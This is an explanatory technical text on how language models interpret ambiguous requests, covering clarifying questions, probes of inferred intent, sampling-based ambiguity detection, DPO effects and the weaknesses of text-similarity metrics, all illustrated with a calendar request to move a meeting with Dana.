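A model can also state each reading of a request and answer all of them instead of asking the user which one they meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to do this. For example, if someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model describes both readings and writes a database query for each.

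The training data need only a set of accepted answers for each request, without any written interpretations or clarifying questions. Each of the model's answers can match at most one accepted answer. The reward for an ambiguous request is *recall*:

recall = total similarity of the matched answers / number of accepted answers

For a clear request it is *precision*, which has the same numerator but divides by the number of answers the model gave. For database queries, similarity is 1 if they return the same results and 0 otherwise. For answers in words, it is a word-overlap score.

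If users may mean either of two meetings with Dana, an answer that covers only Tuesday's gets a recall of 0.5, and one that lists both gets 1. The longer answer still gets 1 if it adds three readings that nobody meant. Precision discourages this padding, but only on clear requests. If the calendar holds one meeting with Dana and the model lists two, the reward is 0.5.

Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model, allowing it up to five readings per request. The trained model found every accepted answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database questions. Before training, the model scored 3.8% when prompted to list readings, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 16.0% at best. On Abg-CoQA, training raised the share from 45.5% to 61.0%.

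The model often listed too many answers. On clear Abg-CoQA questions, the accepted answer was usually in the list, but precision was only 40.7%. The training used three ambiguous examples for every clear one, although clear questions are much more common in the original data. Without this rebalancing, precision on clear questions was 82.1%, but the model listed every answer for only 15.5% of ambiguous questions.

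Saparina and Lapata suggest that answering several readings of a question can work better than asking the user which one they meant. Their model's answers scored 83.0 for embedding similarity to the correct ones, compared with 75.1 for ACT, but the two methods used different base models. A closer comparison used the same trained model for both approaches on ambiguous questions. Listing the readings with their answers covered every correct answer for 61.0% of the Abg-CoQA questions, compared with 55.3% when the model asked a question and a simulated user gave each possible reply. On the database questions, the figures were 74.1% and 63.4%. This comparison was still biased towards listing, because the model was trained to list readings but not to ask questions. Some of the failures when asking also occurred because the simulated user missed a plausible reply.

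Listing readings is less useful when the user wants an action. The assistant can't sensibly move both Dana meetings and let the user choose afterwards. It can offer "Tuesday's to 4 pm" and "Thursday's to 4 pm" and wait, but then it is asking a multiple-choice question. "Later" is also too vague for a short list. The request had 24 readings even when the new time had to fall on the same afternoon. Saparina and Lapata think the best design may be to offer the most likely readings as options and let the user type something else.

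### What each option costs the user

A correct guess costs the user no extra effort. After a wrong one, the user has to notice the mistake and repair it, and a user who doesn't look at the calendar may find out only when Dana fails to turn up. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of answering a question. If the reply always leads to the right action, asking is better than guessing when

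c < (1 − p) · L

If the penalty for asking, c, is 0.2 and 60% of users mean Tuesday, asking is justified only when the penalty for choosing the wrong day exceeds 0.5. If 99% mean Tuesday, that penalty must exceed 20.

A clarifying question delays the work and takes effort to answer. Someone who sends the Dana request and closes the laptop will come back to find no progress. Some users can't answer at all. In an example from Saparina and Lapata, someone reading about Silesia asks which other state ruled it, and may not know enough history to say which century they mean.

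Listing several answers saves the user from replying to a clarifying question, but the user then has to read through the list to find the right one. This takes little time with the names of three states and much more with five database queries. If the model also lists several readings for clear requests, every user has to do this extra reading. Saparina and Lapata measured only coverage and accuracy, so it is still unclear which format people prefer.

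CollabLLM's reward penalises length, but its judge also rewards interaction, which may encourage more questions. None of these methods varies L with the consequences of a mistake, so they don't specifically train a model to be more careful about emailing Dana than about moving a calendar entry.

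## Inferring an intent and acting on it

A model can misread a request or carry it out badly, for example by editing the wrong calendar entry. It can also work out what the user meant and then reply as if it hadn't, and more practice at interpreting requests won't fix that.

If a model's weights are public, researchers can check for this problem by examining its internal representations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called the token's *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as what the user wants. If the probe also works on new wordings, the hidden state probably contains that information in an easily readable form.

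### Recognition or evaluation

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, probed a model for whether people who share something they have made want recognition or a critical evaluation. The messages come in pairs that differ only in their opening. In one pair, the first sender is proud of a birdhouse and the second asks for blunt criticism, but both end with the same announcement that the birdhouse now works. The probe reads the hidden state after this shared ending, just before the model starts its reply.

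A probe could still score well just by detecting a word such as "blunt" earlier in the message. Kwon therefore phrased each intent in eight ways, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier based only on which words each message contained scored 0.48 on this test, which is about chance. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 on five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. It scored 0.99 on two models without instruction training, so they had learned to represent this difference before any preference training.

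The probe could also have been detecting whether the sender had asked for anything, since only those who wanted criticism had. When Kwon made the others ask the model to celebrate with them, the probe still scored at least 0.90 on four models, compared with 0.69 for the word classifier. In a harder version, nobody stated a wish, and the object was either a birthday present for the sender's mother or a piece for a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87–0.95, compared with 0.65 from the words alone.

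Yet Qwen2.5-3B met users' wish for recognition only about 65% of the time, and gave unrequested feedback in its other replies. Kwon then tried *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden state as it generates text. The direction came from a classifier that separated the two intents at layer 30. The table shows how often each model met the wish for recognition.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
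|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

All six models represent the intent equally well, but only the top three show a clear failure. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering, at 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45%, apparently because the model treated it as encouragement to help.

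Kwon also steered towards recognition when the sender had asked for criticism. The share of replies that gave feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one of the smaller Qwen models and from 80% to 12% on the other. If both kinds of message count equally, appropriate replies from these two models fell from about 70% to 53%. On Llama they stayed at about 63%. The loss of feedback isn't surprising, since Kwon applied the same push towards recognition to every message. The steering result shows only that the direction influences behaviour, and a user who wanted criticism would have been better off without the steering.

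Kwon argues that the direction carries the intent rather than just switching feedback on or off, because it is nearly at right angles to a direction fitted to the feedback behaviour. It also had slightly more effect than any of 48 random directions of the same size. On Qwen2.5-3B, reversing the direction changed whether the model gave feedback in a net 14 of 24 cases, compared with 13 for the strongest random direction.

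The causal evidence comes mainly from this one contrast. For senders who wanted support or practical help, the probe scored 0.71–0.86, but steering did no better than random directions. The models are also small, and the largest one probed, Qwen2.5-32B, honoured recognition 78% of the time without steering. Every message also contained some clue to the intent. Nothing in "Push my meeting with Dana to later" indicates whether the user means Tuesday or Thursday, so without more context a probe would have no intent to detect.

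### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Larger models show a similar gap in their outputs. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 search questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When asked to answer the same questions, the models typically gave an answer in over 95% of responses, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

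The models are worse at recognising ambiguity than those figures suggest, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. The prompt also told them to answer, which discourages asking for clarification. The newest models tested were GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both well behind current ones.

More recent models still struggle when they do ask. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested questions such as what Meta's operating income was, which could refer to the whole company or one segment. When GPT-5 could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, it answered 20.2% of the financial questions correctly. Forcing it to ask four questions lowered its score to 1.5%. When it was given the intended reading but not the answer, it got 95.4% right, so it had the knowledge and skill to answer once the reading was settled.

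The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity, so the researchers conclude that the models fail to turn a clarified intent into the right answer. But a yes-or-no reply may rule out one reading without revealing the intended one, so some of the wrong answers could come from models never learning what the user meant.

### Keeping an inference after evidence against it

A model can also make the opposite mistake and act on an inferred intent after it has good reason to doubt that inference. Linguists call an inference from context *cancelable* if the speaker can withdraw it without contradicting what they said. If the assistant assumes that the Dana request is about the next meeting, the user can reply "No, Thursday's" without contradicting the original request.

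*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tests whether models learn when to stop relying on such inferences. A model builds structures from coloured blocks for two speakers. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number of blocks. After a blue tower, for instance, the speaker may ask for a stack of two blocks without naming a colour, and the natural inference is that they should be blue. This kind of inference is always right for one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, but is right in only 4 of the 12 cases for the other, Literal Lisa. The model sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn how the speakers differ.

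In the first experiment, models couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. With Lisa, Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the plausible reading in 92.4% of cases, the same rate as with Pia. GPT-5.1 did so in 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 70%. Keeping to that reading isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reading that is right a third of the time can still be the best guess if the other two thirds are spread over several colours or heights. Claude's confidence is more revealing. On underspecified instructions, it was only 0.1 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, while GPT's was 0.6 points lower, so GPT had detected that something was wrong.

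The second experiment let models ask one question per instruction. Models gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. A wrong guess scores 20 points less than a correct one, so a question that settles the matter is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 25%. That chance is zero with Pia and about 67% with Lisa. Following the plausible reading of Lisa's instructions therefore loses 3.3 points on average, while asking and then building correctly gains 5. A model that had learned about both speakers would ask Lisa about all 12 underspecified instructions and ask Pia nothing.

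| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this. GPT never asked Lisa anything, even though its confidence had fallen the most in the first experiment. Gemini asked Lisa the ideal number of questions but asked Pia almost as many, which wasted nearly 60 points. Claude barely distinguished between the speakers either, although its overall accuracy would make it look best at understanding what people mean.

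The task is deliberately artificial, and real users rarely set a fixed penalty for a question. But the same problem arises when a user keeps correcting a calendar assistant from "the next meeting" to a later one. After several corrections, the assistant should stop assuming that this user means the next meeting, or at least ask.

### When every sample agrees

Some tools look for unclear requests by sampling several answers from a model and asking the user a question if the answers differ in substance. This works only if unclear requests produce varied answers, which preference training can prevent. In the 60/40 Dana example, the model moved Tuesday's meeting 93% of the time after training. All ten samples in a set would therefore move Tuesday's meeting about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48), even though 40% of users mean Thursday.

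Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens in programming. They call it *semantic collapse* when all the sampled programs behave identically on the test inputs. One task from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list containing numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, while the benchmark's tests expected the largest *integer*.

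They used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled ten programs per task from each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3–73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewrite. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8–61.6%.

Agreement among the programs is a problem only when their shared reading is wrong. On 23–55% of the rewritten tasks, the programs all agreed and all failed the original task's tests, compared with 10–16% of the original tasks. These results show that the models often gave no sign of guessing, but not that they should have guessed better, since the missing requirement may be impossible to recover in some rewrites.

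Detecting rarer readings takes many more samples. If another reading has probability ε, the chance of missing it in k samples is (1 − ε)^k. Ten samples keep that chance below 5% only for readings with a probability of at least 26%, and 25 samples only for readings with a probability of at least 11%. A reading with a probability of 1% requires about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

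Even unlimited sampling reveals only the readings that a model can produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes these from all the readings that a request permits, since the model may know only some of them. If a user knows of a meeting with Dana that isn't in the calendar, no number of samples is likely to include it.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks a question only when GPT-4.1-mini's programs disagree. On the ambiguous tasks, the tool raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, which was 24.5 points below the model's score on the original tasks. For 23% of the tasks, it returned a wrong program without asking a question. After one question, the share of tasks where all the programs agreed on a wrong answer rose to 37.3%, partly because the question sometimes addressed a difference between two wrong programs, so answering it made the programs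 consistent but not correct.

The underspecification and the users' replies were all artificial, so the numbers may differ for requests that people write themselves, but the basic problem doesn't depend on those numbers. Disagreement among samples is useful evidence of uncertainty, but samples may agree just because the model has a strong default.

### Internal signals of missing information

A probe might detect an unclear request even when every sampled answer agrees. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested how far such probes generalise. They trained probes to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

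The probes worked well on new data when the same kind of information was missing. When trained on one set and tested on another, they scored 0.77–0.97 across six models for maths problems that lacked a necessary quantity, and 0.77–0.90 for questions about passages that lacked the answer. They were much less reliable when transferred between maths problems and passage questions, with some scores well below 0.5. A probe that detects a missing number in a maths problem may therefore not detect that "later" lacks a time.

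Conversations were even harder for the probes. The researchers built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time, and labelled whether the model had enough information at each point. Probes trained on single questions mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they normally work best. In 74–98% of conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information before it did, typically one or two turns early.

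Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, but a probe can do well just by tracking the turn number, because later turns usually have enough information. When the researchers compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier that used only the user's words scored 0.79.

Kamiński and colleagues then used the conversation probes to decide when a model should ask a clarifying question. A simulated user answered these questions using the requirements not yet revealed. They compared this method with the model replying as usual, the model reading a recap of the user's messages before its final answer, and a version that asked questions according to the true labels. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

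| Model | Replies as usual | Recap | Probe decides | True labels decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 83.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8% | 82.5% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 86.1% |

Information was missing in 74–88% of the turns where the probe prompted a question, compared with 54–58% when the timing was random. But perfect detection would have added at most 8 percentage points, and on Qwen even that did worse than replying as usual. Most of the remaining difficulty was in how the models used the user's answers. The recap, which does not detect missing information, did at least as well as the probe on all four models.

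### Why a model might improve after DPO

Suppose a developer trains a calendar assistant with DPO and it starts moving the right meeting more often. It may have become better at inferring the user's intent from context. It may infer intent no better than before but act on it more often. Or it may have learned a new default, such as always choosing the next meeting, which happens to suit most test requests.

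There is some reason to doubt that better inference is the usual cause. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two responses people preferred. In most cases, the probes' accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points between pretrained models and their preference-optimised versions. The information was mostly present in the pretrained models already, although the probes were only about 60% accurate on two of the three datasets.

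In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) give an example of training that strengthens the link between a representation and a choice. They steered OLMo-2-32B along a direction for good or bad feelings while it processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then turned the steering off and had it choose a zone. The direction barely changed across training stages, but its influence on the choice grew, mainly during DPO. An inferred intent might gain influence in the same way, though their experiment did not test user intent.

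DPO can also create a default. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect as roughly adding one fixed direction to the final hidden state, whatever the prompt. The log-odds between two possible next tokens are a linear function of that hidden state. The two responses in the Dana pair first differ at the name of the day, so a fixed shift would add the same amount to the log-odds of "Tuesday" over "Thursday" for every user.

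Suppose these log-odds are +1 when earlier messages point to Tuesday and −1 when they point to Thursday. The model chooses correctly about 73% of the time in both cases. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises its accuracy to 95% for users who mean Tuesday but lowers it to 27% for those who mean Thursday. If 80% of the test users mean Tuesday, overall accuracy rises from 73% to 82%, and the developer may conclude that the model infers users' intent better.

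To detect this, the developer can write matched conversations that end in the same request but contain different clues, and test the model on them before and after DPO. The developer can also train a separate probe for the intended day on each version of the model, which helps to distinguish improvements in inferring the day from improvements in acting on that inference.

| Reason for the gain | Accuracy when clues point to Tuesday | Accuracy when clues point to Thursday | Probe accuracy |
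|---|---|---|---|
| Better inference | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Acting on what the model already inferred | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| New default of Tuesday | Rises | Falls | Stays the same |

Removing the clues also helps. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) similarly masked the task description in three simulated environments. GPT-5.6-Sol could ask what the task was, but it acted instead in 81.3%, 36.7% and 94.6% of its responses. If the calendar assistant chooses Tuesday much more often after DPO without clues, it has probably acquired a default. It could also acquire a default of asking a question every time, so the test should include users with only one Dana meeting.

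A probe that already scores 1.00, like Kwon's, can't show any improvement. Lower probe accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean worse inference, because DPO can rearrange a representation without much visible effect on outputs. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that DPO made preferred and rejected responses harder for a linear probe to separate in two of three model families, while a judge model's average scores for those two families rose by no more than about 0.1 out of 10.

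High probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining probes with steering for this reason. In the Dana case, the developer could steer the hidden state towards Tuesday and towards Thursday, with the same strength before and after DPO. If steering affects the chosen day more strongly in both directions after training, while probe accuracy stays the same, the model has probably become better at acting on an intent it could already infer. If only the outputs are available, the developer can still use the matched conversations to detect a new default, but can't tell whether the model has become better at inferring the intent or at acting on it.

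## What text similarity scores compute

Some text similarity scores, such as the BLEU figures for CollabLLM's documents, count shared words, while others, such as A-IPO's Response Similarity, compare learned vectors. A rise in such a score after DPO means different things depending on what the score computes.

These scores compare an output with a reference text and don't take the user's request as an input, so they reflect what the user meant only if the reference does. If the user meant Thursday's meeting but the person who wrote the reference assumed Tuesday's, an output that moves Thursday's meeting will lose points.

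### Counting shared words

Suppose the assistant writes out the change it is about to make, and the reference text is "Move the meeting with Dana from 2 pm to 4 pm on Tuesday", which has 13 words. Let r be the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

*ROUGE-1* counts the single words that the two texts share. Call this number m, and let each word in the reference match at most one word in the output. Precision is m / c, the share of the output that matches. Recall is m / r, the share of the reference that the output covers. Their usual combination is

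F1 = 2m / (c + r)

*ROUGE-L* replaces m with L, the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other.

*BLEU* uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Then

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output length c is at least the reference length r, and exp(1 − r / c) if the output is shorter. Without it, an output of four well-chosen words could get a perfect score, because BLEU has no recall term. BLEU normally pools the n-gram counts over a whole test set, but developers often compute it for single texts.

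If the output is the reference sentence with "Thursday" at the end, 12 of its 13 words match, so its ROUGE-1 is 24/26, or about 0.92, even though the assistant is about to move the wrong meeting. The sentence "Tuesday meeting with Dana now starts at 4 pm" describes exactly what the user wanted, but only six of its nine words match, so its ROUGE-1 is 12/22, or about 0.55.

The table adds two more wrong outputs. It ignores capital letters and counts "Don't" as one word.

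| Output | Right? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, but ending in "Thursday" | No | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Reference, but starting with "Don't move" | No | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Reference, but "from 4 pm to 2 pm" | No | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| "Tuesday meeting with Dana now starts at 4 pm" | Yes | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

All three scores put the only correct output last.

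ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it gives a perfect score to the sentence with the two times swapped. ROUGE-L and BLEU give that sentence a lower score. But ROUGE-L also gives the correct sentence a lower score for putting "Tuesday" first, which doesn't change the meaning.

BLEU gives the correct sentence a score of 0 because the sentence shares no run of four words with the reference, which makes p₄ zero and therefore the whole product zero. Developers often avoid this by *smoothing*, which adds a small amount to the counts. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of p₂, p₃ and p₄ raises the score to about 0.21, still far below the others.

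BLEU's penalty for a wrong word also depends on its position. "Thursday" comes last, so only one n-gram of each length fails to match. If a single wrong word is in the middle of a 13-word sentence, up to four of the ten 4-grams fail to match and BLEU falls to about 0.76, although moving the wrong meeting is just as bad in either case.

These scores all treat any two words as either identical or unrelated, and every word as equally important. Writing "shift" instead of "move" lowers an output's score as much as naming the wrong day.

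### Comparing vectors

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduces a score meant to recognise paraphrases. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore passes both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It compares two vectors u and v by their *cosine similarity*,

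cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

R = (1/r) · Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j)

P = (1/c) · Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here x_i are the reference token vectors, y_j are the output token vectors, and r and c count tokens instead of words. These are ROUGE-1's recall, precision and F1, with partial credit for words that are similar but not identical.

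Partial credit can raise the score of the correct sentence, since "starts at 4 pm" can now get some credit for its similarity to "to 4 pm", but it also raises the score of the wrong one. Suppose the cosine between "Tuesday" and "Thursday" is 0.9, and treat each of the 13 words as one token. If the other 12 match perfectly, the score is (12 + 0.9) / 13 ≈ 0.99. Exact matching gave the same sentence 0.92, so in this case the vectors make the problem worse.

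A better language model wouldn't help much, because the formula averages over tokens. Even if "Tuesday" and "Thursday" had a cosine of 0, the sentence would still get 0.92. The score would fall below 0.85 only if their cosine were under −0.95, which means almost opposite vectors. In practice, changing the day also shifts the vectors of the words around it, so the actual score would be a little lower.

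BERTScore can weight each token by its *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it, so rare words count more. If "Tuesday" counted five times as much as each of the other words, the Thursday sentence would still score (12 + 5 × 0.9) / 17 ≈ 0.97. In a test set full of calendar requests, names of days are common, so idf could give them little weight even though they matter most there.

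The scores are also hard to interpret. They can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that the scores fall in a much narrower range in practice. They therefore suggest estimating a baseline b, the average score of a million random pairs of sentences, and reporting (score − b) / (1 − b). If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking of outputs.

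*Embedding cosine* uses a model to turn each whole text into one vector, then takes the cosine between the two vectors. A paraphrase can score high even when no individual words correspond. But a single vector summarises the entire text, so changing a detail such as the day may hardly alter it, and the cosine doesn't show which detail caused a difference.

There is good evidence that BERTScore tracks translation quality. Zhang and colleagues correlated each metric's average scores with human ratings of 149 translation systems. For translation from German into English, the correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore's F and 0.971 for BLEU. BERTScore was less reliable for Turkish, where its correlation was 0.50 and BLEU's was 0.66, with only five systems to compare.

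These correlations are for averages over many sentences, where a few badly scored ones hardly matter. Translation also differs from the Dana request because the source sentence largely determines what the translation should say, so a good reference comes close to stating everything the reader wants. The reference for an underspecified request has to add details that the request leaves open.

BERTScore also did better than the older scores on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. PAWS relies heavily on swapping words within a sentence, as in the 2 pm and 4 pm example, so it doesn't directly test whether a score detects a replaced name or number, or an added "don't".

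### Sixty pairs of user stories

In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of how well several of these scores separate paraphrases from changes in meaning, using 60 pairs of texts. They needed a way to compare the *user stories* that models wrote from C++ programs with those that people had written. A user story is a short statement of who needs a feature, what it should do and why.

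Twenty pairs had the same meaning and only small changes in wording. Another 20 had the same meaning, but about half the words differed. The last 20 had clearly different meanings, such as encrypting stored documents for security and compressing them to save space. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Score | Same meaning, small changes | Same meaning, half the words changed | Different meaning |
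|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |
| BERTScore with BERT-base | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore with DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |

The heavier paraphrases score only 9 points higher on BLEU and 5 points higher on ROUGE-L than the pairs with different meanings. By comparison, rewording a story without changing its meaning lowered BLEU by 25 points. Unrelated sentences would normally have a BLEU close to zero, so 56 for the pairs with different meanings is surprisingly high. User stories follow a template ("As a …, I want … so that …"), which probably explains much of the overlap.

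Ouf and colleagues chose BERTScore with BERT-base, which had the widest gap at 25 points. They rejected RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large because both gave high scores to pairs with different meanings. The choice is reasonable, but those high scores don't prove that RoBERTa-large is worse. If random pairs average 80 with that model, rescaling the scores so that 80 becomes 0 turns its 96 and 81 into 80 and 5. A 15-point gap may be enough if scores vary little within each group, but the published table gives only averages.

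The test also leaves out the case that matters most for the Dana request, a small change in wording that changes the meaning. All its pairs with small changes kept the same meaning. Those pairs scored 97 with BERT-base, and an output with the wrong day would score much like them on any of these metrics.

The researchers then turned the averages into a scale. They called a story faithful at 0.90 or above, an adequate paraphrase from 0.66 to 0.90, and divergent in meaning at 0.65 or below. Stories for programs longer than 200 lines averaged at least 0.74 with every model, so they concluded that no model had crossed the boundary where meaning is lost. But 0.74 is about halfway between 0.85, the average for heavier paraphrases, and 0.60, the average for different meanings. An average of 0.74 could also come from a mix of good and wrong stories. The Thursday sentence would very likely count as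 faithful on this scale.

A developer who wants to use a similarity score for calendar requests could, with little effort, run a more relevant version of this test by writing five variants of each of 50 reference texts. Four variants would each contain one error (a different day, a different name, a different time, or an added "don't"), and the fifth would be a correct paraphrase. If the score doesn't usually rank the paraphrase above the other four, it can't reliably detect these mistakes.

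### When most of the text should stay the same

Similarity scores can also be high when a user asks for a change to an existing text and the model doesn't make it. Suppose an invitation reads "Meeting with Dana on Tuesday at 2 pm in the small room", and the user asks for the time to be 4 pm. The correct result differs from the original by one word out of twelve, so a model that returns the invitation unchanged gets a ROUGE-1 of 11/12, or 0.92.

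*SARI*, a score that researchers first used for simplifying text, handles this by looking at the original as well as the output and the reference. It asks which n-grams the model added, kept and deleted, and compares these with what the reference added, kept and deleted:

SARI = (F_add + F_keep + P_del) / 3

F_add and F_keep are F1 scores. P_del is a precision, the share of the model's deleted n-grams that the reference also deletes. Each part is an average over n-grams of one to four words, and people usually multiply the result by 100.

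The next table applies this to the invitation, using single words only to keep the arithmetic short.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | F_add | F_keep | P_del | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.92 | 0 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.65 |
| "2" becomes "3" | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "2" becomes "4", "small" becomes "large" | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| "2" becomes "4" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SARI gives different scores to three failures that ROUGE-1 scores equally, and it gives the correct edit a clearly higher score. But the unchanged invitation still scores 0.65. Because nothing was deleted, its deletion precision is zero divided by zero, which some implementations count as 1. If this were counted as 0, the invitation would score 0.32.

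This makes it important to report what copying the input would score. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) does so when comparing two kinds of small editing model, each at 100 million and 300 million parameters. One, Reviser-Edit, moves a cursor through the draft to delete and insert words, so it can leave the rest alone. The other writes out the whole text again. On CoEdIT, a test set of requests to correct grammar, paraphrase text or remove biased wording, Reviser-Edit scored 7.2 SARI points higher than the other model at the smaller size and 4.5 points higher at the larger.

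Copying the input scored 57.9 on the same test. Keeping words can contribute at most 33.3 points, so the rest must be credit for parts where a copy had nothing to add or delete.

Comparing the models with copying changes how their results look. On requests to remove biased wording, where Reviser-Edit's lead comes from, the scores were:

| Size | Rewriting the whole text | Reviser-Edit | Copying the input |
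|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 49.0 | 66.5 | 69.1 |
| 300 million | 57.2 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

Judging by the last column, Reviser-Edit probably leads because it did less damage to text that should have stayed the same, which is also how Diab explains the lead. Without that column, Reviser-Edit would look much better at removing bias. A user who asked for neutral wording and got the original text back would not be satisfied, even though the original has the highest score. Reviser-Edit also left most of the texts it had to paraphrase nearly unchanged.

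On grammar requests, both kinds of model beat copying by 4–8 points, so at least some of their edits were useful. On IteraTeR, a set of sentences that people had revised, copying scored 66.7 and none of the models tested did better. A SARI of 60 on this test is therefore no evidence of successful editing. Some of the edits may still have been good, because there are many good ways to revise a sentence and the score rewards only those in the reference.

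### Scoring only the edited words

Another solution is to remove the unchanged text before computing the score. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HyperEdit*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to edit code, LaTeX documents, Wikipedia text and specialised languages such as those for database queries. They point out that unchanged words usually make up most of an edited text, so a model can get a high BLEU score without making the right edit.

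Their *Diff-BLEU* therefore computes BLEU only on the *edited spans*, the words that the reference changed and the words that the model changed:

Diff-BLEU = BLEU(edited spans of the reference, edited spans of the output)

*Diff-ROUGE-L* does the same with the F1 version of ROUGE-L. For the invitation, the reference's edited span is "4". An unchanged invitation has an empty span and scores 0, and one with "3" also scores 0. If the model writes "4" but also changes "small" to "large", its span is "4 large" and its Diff-ROUGE-L is 2/3. These scores are much closer to what the user cares about than a score of 0.92 for all three.

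Zeng and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of how to find these spans, though. In the main text, they align the original with the target text, but in the detailed algorithm they align the reference with the model's output and discard whatever matches, which would throw away the correct edits. As printed, the algorithm also adds the same words to both lists of spans at every step, so any output that differs from the reference would score 1. The reported scores are far below 1, so the code presumably works differently, and a developer couldn't reproduce Diff-BLEU from the printed steps.

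General-purpose models had an average Diff-BLEU of 0.09–0.13. FineEdit-Pro, an earlier model trained for editing, reached 0.144, HyperEdit reached 0.157, and HyperEdit-Pro, which can read longer inputs without cutting them, reached 0.187. The improvements of 9% and 30% over FineEdit-Pro reported in the abstract for HyperEdit and HyperEdit-Pro are gains of 0.013 and 0.043, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. HyperEdit-Pro scored more than three times as high as FineEdit-Pro on code (0.171 compared with 0.050) but lower on Wikipedia text (0.286 compared with 0.362).

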